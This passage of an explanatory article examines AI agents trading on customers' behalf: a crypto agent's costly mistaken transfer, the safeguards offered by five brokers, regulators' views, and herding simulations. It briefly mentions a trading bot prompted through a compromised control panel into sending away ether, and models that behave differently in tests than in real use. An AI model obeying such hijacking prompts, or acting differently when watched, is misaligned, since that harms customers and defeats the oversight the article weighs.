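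Pash put the loss at about $450,000, and HodlFM put the tokens' market value at $441,788. But the recipient sold them all within about 15 minutes and received only about $40,000, or 9% of that value, because there were too few buyers. Pash could not have sold them quickly for much more. He also reported that the token's price recovered within an hour and that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, because the publicity increased trading and the agent received a fee on every trade.

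Edge & Node, a crypto company, attributed the mistake to the lack of a hard limit on transaction size. Pash's analysis focuses on memory and on checking balances before and after a purchase. Better memory would have prevented this mistake, but a limit would have worked whatever the agent had lost track of. A $1,000 limit on any single transfer would have blocked this one and allowed the intended tip. A limit on the number of tokens would also have worked, since the agent sent roughly a thousand times as many as it had just bought.

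Two apparent safeguards did not work. Pash had told the agent to "make no mistakes", an instruction that could not block a transfer. He had also put only $50,000 in the wallet, but the strangers' gift raised the amount at risk to several times that.

A transfer limit also helps when the cause is an attack. In an earlier case, according to HodlFM, someone broke into the control panel of the trading bot aixbt and prompted it to send away $106,200 of the cryptocurrency ether.

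### What five platforms offer

According to *Is agentic trading safe?* by the consumer finance site Finder, the US broker Public began offering agents on 31 March 2026, followed by Robinhood in May and by Coinbase and SoFi in June. Webull launched its version the same year. Finder compared the disclosures of all five companies. The table combines its comparison with what Robinhood and Public have published.

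| Service | Separate account | Spending cap | Approval by the customer | Stopping the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Yes | The money in the account | Of each trade, by default for in-app agents; still being introduced for outside agents | Disconnect with one tap |
| Public | None reported | None reported | Of the plan, before it starts | Edit, pause or shut down at any time |
| SoFi (Composer) | None reported | None reported | Customer sets the trading rules in advance | None reported |
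| Coinbase for Agents | Yes | Set by the customer, for total capital and for each trade | None reported | None reported |
| Webull | None; connects to the main account | None reported | None reported | None reported |

All five leave the customer with the loss if the agent makes a bad decision. Robinhood does not control, supervise or audit the agents, according to its *Put institutional power to work*. Its support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did, which may help in a dispute, but the company does not promise to repay anyone. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers US customers for up to $500,000 when a broker fails and their assets are missing. It does not cover bad trades in a customer's account at a solvent broker.

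These protections differ in who enforces them. Robinhood's agents can read all of a customer's accounts, but Robinhood's systems let them trade only in the dedicated one. Suppose a customer has $100,000 at Robinhood, including $5,000 in the agent's account, and asks the agent to put 20% into one stock. The customer means 20% of the agent's account, or $1,000. If the agent instead takes 20% of everything it can see, it tries to buy $20,000 of the stock. This restriction protects the other $95,000, but the agent can still put the whole $5,000 into that stock.

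A separate account limits the customer's losses much better than it limits the agent's trading. If an agent with $5,000 repeatedly buys and sells shares with its full balance, and each round costs 0.1%, the account still has about $1,840 after 1,000 rounds. By then the agent has bought about $3.2 million of shares. A customer who trades with borrowed money can lose more than the deposit.

Coinbase's limits on trade size and total capital come closest to the pre-trade controls that professional firms use. Coinbase compared its service to handing over a gift card instead of access to the whole account. At its launch, Robinhood promised a spending limit that only the customer controls, but for a separate product, a credit card for agents. Its launch statement mentions no such limit on trades, apart from the money in the account.

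Approval depends more on how the customer connects the agent. In September 2026 Robinhood announced agents that run inside its own app, with approval of each trade switched on by default. Finder reported in its guide to the service that approvals for outside agents were still rolling out and that some customers did not have them. Those customers can tell the agent to ask before it trades, but they have to rely on it to obey. Even an agent that follows its usual routine can make a serious mistake, as Lobstar Wilde did when it sent everything because it had the wrong balance.

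Public addresses the risk of misinterpretation earlier, by having the customer approve a plan before the agent trades. The customer describes a task in plain language, and the agent carries out the approved plan whenever its conditions are met. Public promises that the agent will do nothing beyond the plan. A customer who reads the plan carefully can catch a mistake before the first trade, but one who misses it has approved every trade that repeats it. Public's terms also make customers responsible for checking that an agent still suits them as their circumstances change. Permissions that expire would force that check, but Finder lists none at any of the five platforms.

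Disconnecting an agent may leave its orders in the market. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* states that disabling the agent prevents new instructions but does not cancel orders Robinhood already received. Robinhood wrote this agreement for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, so the terms for customers may differ.

Robinhood reported about 200,000 agent accounts and more than $1.6 billion of trading through them, an average of roughly $8,000 per account. The total is small compared with the $189 billion of orders that Citigroup sent to its algorithm in one morning.

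### Approving every action, or stopping the whole market

A person can reasonably approve each trade when there are only three a day. If a firm sends 200,000 orders a day and each takes five seconds to approve, it would need about 35 people working eight hours, and they would probably soon start approving orders without reading them. Even private customers may face too many orders to review, because Robinhood plans to let its agents research and trade continuously.

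In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a person to approve every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic". She argued that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements might be needed.

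Her main worry about trading was that many agents might respond alike to the same prompt or event and make a volatile market worse. Regulators would then have to ask whether anyone could observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm managed its own models properly. She suggested studying whether markets need a guardrail, like a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. The Bank has not proposed such a stop.

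A way for an exchange to stop only a faulty model's orders would be hard to build. Each order would need a tag identifying the model, much like the tags India requires for algorithms that private investors use. Even then, some of the blocked orders would probably be hedges that customers needed. Without tags, the exchange would have to halt trading for everyone, as happened in Mumbai in 2012.

Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described Breeden's speech as a signal that finance needs rules written specifically for AI, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Her wording was more tentative. She also noted that trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

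International bodies have moved cautiously. On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators but cannot impose rules on them, published a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. A week later the leaders of the G7 countries asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks and opportunities further.

### Whether existing rules are enough

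US regulators have mostly said that their existing rules apply to AI trading systems. Cahill Gordon & Reindel's *AI Compliance Considerations* (2025), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that the SEC and FINRA regard their rules as technology-neutral, so a broker has the same duties of supervision, record-keeping and risk management whether it uses people or AI. The SEC proposed specific rules on AI and similar technologies in 2023 but withdrew them in June 2025. According to Finance Magnates, the CFTC has also stated that AI trading tools fall under existing oversight rules.

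There is a good argument for this position. A mistaken order for 610,000 shares does the same damage whether a clerk or a language model enters it, and a broker's pre-trade control can refuse it without identifying which one did. Rules about a particular kind of agent could also be out of date before they took effect. Breeden's own warning that the technology may keep surprising regulators supports this objection.

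The argument is weaker for orders that are acceptable one by one but that the customer never wanted. In the example of the 360 purchases, each order is small and correctly priced, and the customer may have enough money for all of them. The US market access rule does not clearly require the broker to find out what a private customer meant. Robinhood says it does not supervise the agent, and it is unclear whether the agent's developer has any duty to the customer. The customer is left to catch the unwanted orders, but may have bought the service to avoid watching the market.

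On 23 June 2026 seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC about this gap. They asked whether the agency had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size, or procedures for approving trades. They also asked what liability an AI developer bears when its agent trades for a private investor. They requested answers by 31 July, but Finder had found no report of a public reply by late August.

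FINRA had already listed AI agents as a risk in its 2026 oversight report. It warned that agents might act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. FINRA recommended that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and decide where people need to oversee them. It left the choice of safeguards to the brokers.

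A regulator could require every broker that accepts automated orders from private customers to offer a daily spending cap, set by the customer and enforced by the broker. The rule would not need to mention AI, and a $100 cap would have stopped the 360 purchases after the first. It would not prevent thousands of agents from selling at once, because each could stay within its own cap.

### Simulating a herd of agents

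The Bank of England is experimenting with simulations of that problem, together with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Their Project Logos places agents built on language models in an artificial financial market to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding, when many traders make the same trade at the same time. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank of England told members of parliament in April that it planned to test for herding, in reply to criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden gave no results in her speech.

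A calculation shows why the design matters. Suppose 200,000 agents each hold $5,000 of shares, and each has a 10% chance of selling everything after a piece of bad news. The three rows differ only in how many agents make the same decision.

| How the agents decide | Sales nine times out of ten | Sales one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | About $100 million | About $100 million |
| Half independently, half identically | About $50 million | About $550 million |
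| All identically | None | $1 billion |

Average sales are $100 million in every row, so a regulator who looked only at the average, or tested one agent at a time, would see no difference between the rows. In the worst case, the agents sell about a quarter as much as the futures program did in May 2010, though they would probably spread their sales over many different shares.

A simulation can measure how often agents reach the same decision, which is only assumed in this example. Unlike in a real market, researchers can repeat the same day, first with every agent using the same model and then with several models or different instructions, and count how many agents sell each time. They can also repeat the day with a trading halt to see whether it helps.

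The results would depend heavily on the market the researchers built. If they included too few investors willing to buy after a fall, the agents would look more dangerous than they are. To apply the results to a real market, a regulator would need to know how many agents use the same model and how much money they control, and have to guess how many customers would disconnect their agents during a crash.

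The models themselves are also difficult to test. Breeden mentioned evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. A model trained on accounts of the 2010 crash might recognise a replay of it and buy at the bottom. Developers also replace their models often, so a finding about one version may not hold for the version customers connect to their accounts a few months later.
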